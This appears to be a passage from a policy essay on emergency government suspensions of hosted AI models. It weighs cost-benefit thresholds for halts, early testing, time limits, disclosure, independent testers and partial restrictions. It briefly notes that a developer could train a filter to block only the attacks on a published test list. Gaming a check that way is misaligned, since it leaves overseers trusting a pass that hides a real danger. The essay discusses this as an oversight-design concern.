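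Supporters of strong emergency powers can object that ending a suspension quickly isn't always good. If the model is dangerous, every extra day of suspension prevents harm, and a rule designed to shorten suspensions will sometimes allow the release of a model that should have stayed off. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who supports the Kill Switch bill, called it a first step and mentioned the risk of human extinction in a statement quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

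The objection is correct about individual days. A halt is worth keeping while

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm the model would then do each day, and C is the daily cost of the halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the halt costs $20 million a day and a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm a day. The halt is worth keeping as long as p is above 2%. An official who puts the danger at 10% should refuse to lift it, and will be right to refuse on day 100 as well if nothing has changed p in the meantime.

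The probability that the model is dangerous, p, will stay at 10% until somebody tests something. Suppose a test exists that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes one time in ten. If the model passes, p falls to about 1.1% (0.01 ÷ 0.91), and the halt no longer does more good than harm. Running the test after nearly two years instead of in the first week would give the same result, but users would have gone without the model in the meantime. A good procedure therefore gets the evidence early, which will shorten some suspensions and lengthen others.

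Rival models lower H, because H includes only the harm that the halt prevents. If users could do 95% of the damage with other models, the halt would prevent only $50 million of harm a day, and p would have to exceed 40% to justify it. But every company can make this argument by pointing to its rivals, and then no model would be worth halting. When several models share a dangerous ability, it is better to set a standard for all of them.

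If H is large enough, even a tiny probability p justifies a halt, and no available test could lower p enough to justify lifting it. An automatic lapse would then be a mistake. But officials who believe they face such a danger should say so, because that belief commits them to something close to a ban.

### Choosing the terms of an order

A limit of ten business days would have ended the June order on 29 June, one day before the government lifted it. The closeness of the dates is a coincidence, but it shows that a short limit need not have changed much. It might have made things worse, because Anthropic built its new classifier while its models were offline, and a company that knows an order will lapse has less reason to make an expensive repair. The limit would also have given the House members, and customers such as Legion, a date to plan around.

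Longer time limits matter more in long suspensions. With a three-month limit, the FAA would have had to renew the 737 MAX grounding six times. Each renewal would probably have been justified, and the agency would have had to explain each time what work remained. A renewal requirement is only useful if renewing takes some effort. The Sloan ruling and the European procedure both ensure this by sending longer halts to a slower process or a different body. For hosted models, a short summary order, with a hearing required for any longer suspension, would work well unless the danger is so grave that letting the order lapse by oversight would be intolerable.

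**Published evidence.** Publishing the details of a jailbreak or a weakness in encryption would help people use it, which is a reason to withhold the method. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact of a halt, the kind of danger, the test results and the standard the model failed. The December statement on cryptography is a fair example of how much a company can disclose while keeping its methods secret. The Kill Switch bill, by contrast, exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from public records law and does not require the Secretary's report to Congress to be public.

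Italy's written conditions for lifting its ChatGPT suspension helped users mostly by limiting the regulator's discretion. Officials may not know enough on the first day to write such conditions, but they can wait a week or two, as Italy did. A company may also meet the wording of the conditions without removing the underlying danger. This is harder to prevent for AI than for privacy notices, because a developer can train a filter to block exactly the attacks on a published list. The government could publish the pass mark and keep some of the attacks secret. Officials should also be free to add conditions when they find a new fault, provided they have to explain each addition.

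**An independent tester.** VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models thoroughly. But the NSA also breaks codes, and it was reportedly the agency that asked companies to stop finding weaknesses. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan thinks oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation", on the same day as the Kill Switch bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees.

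Adding another body can cause delay, as it did with Japan's reactors, but a separate tester does not need a veto. It can report by a fixed date and leave the choice to the official, who would then have to explain any decision that went against the result. In June, this would at least have settled whether CAISI's findings supported the order, which is still unclear.

Judges are poor at deciding whether a model is dangerous, and classified evidence makes this harder. They are better at recognizing that an agency applied a rule about particular countries to all foreigners. The Kill Switch bill would let them review such misuse, but too late to help in a suspension lasting a few weeks. South Korean courts were useful because they could stay an order before it did damage. An automatic stay would be reckless if the danger were real, so a more sensible rule would keep the order in force and guarantee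 the company a hearing within days.

**Partial return.** Officials can restrict a hosted model in smaller steps than any aircraft. The Kill Switch bill lists several partial restrictions, including slowing responses, disabling one ability, blocking particular accounts and going back to an earlier version. In June, officials could have asked Anthropic to block the kind of request that Amazon had exploited and leave the rest of Fable 5 running. This might have failed if the fault was in the filter that any restriction relied on.

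Restoring a model to some users first is politically riskier. The Commerce Department's list for Mythos 5 gave vetted defenders their tool back sooner, but it also let officials favour companies they liked. Users abroad had no say. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). His task would be easier if the government published its criteria for admitting users and applied them to allies too.
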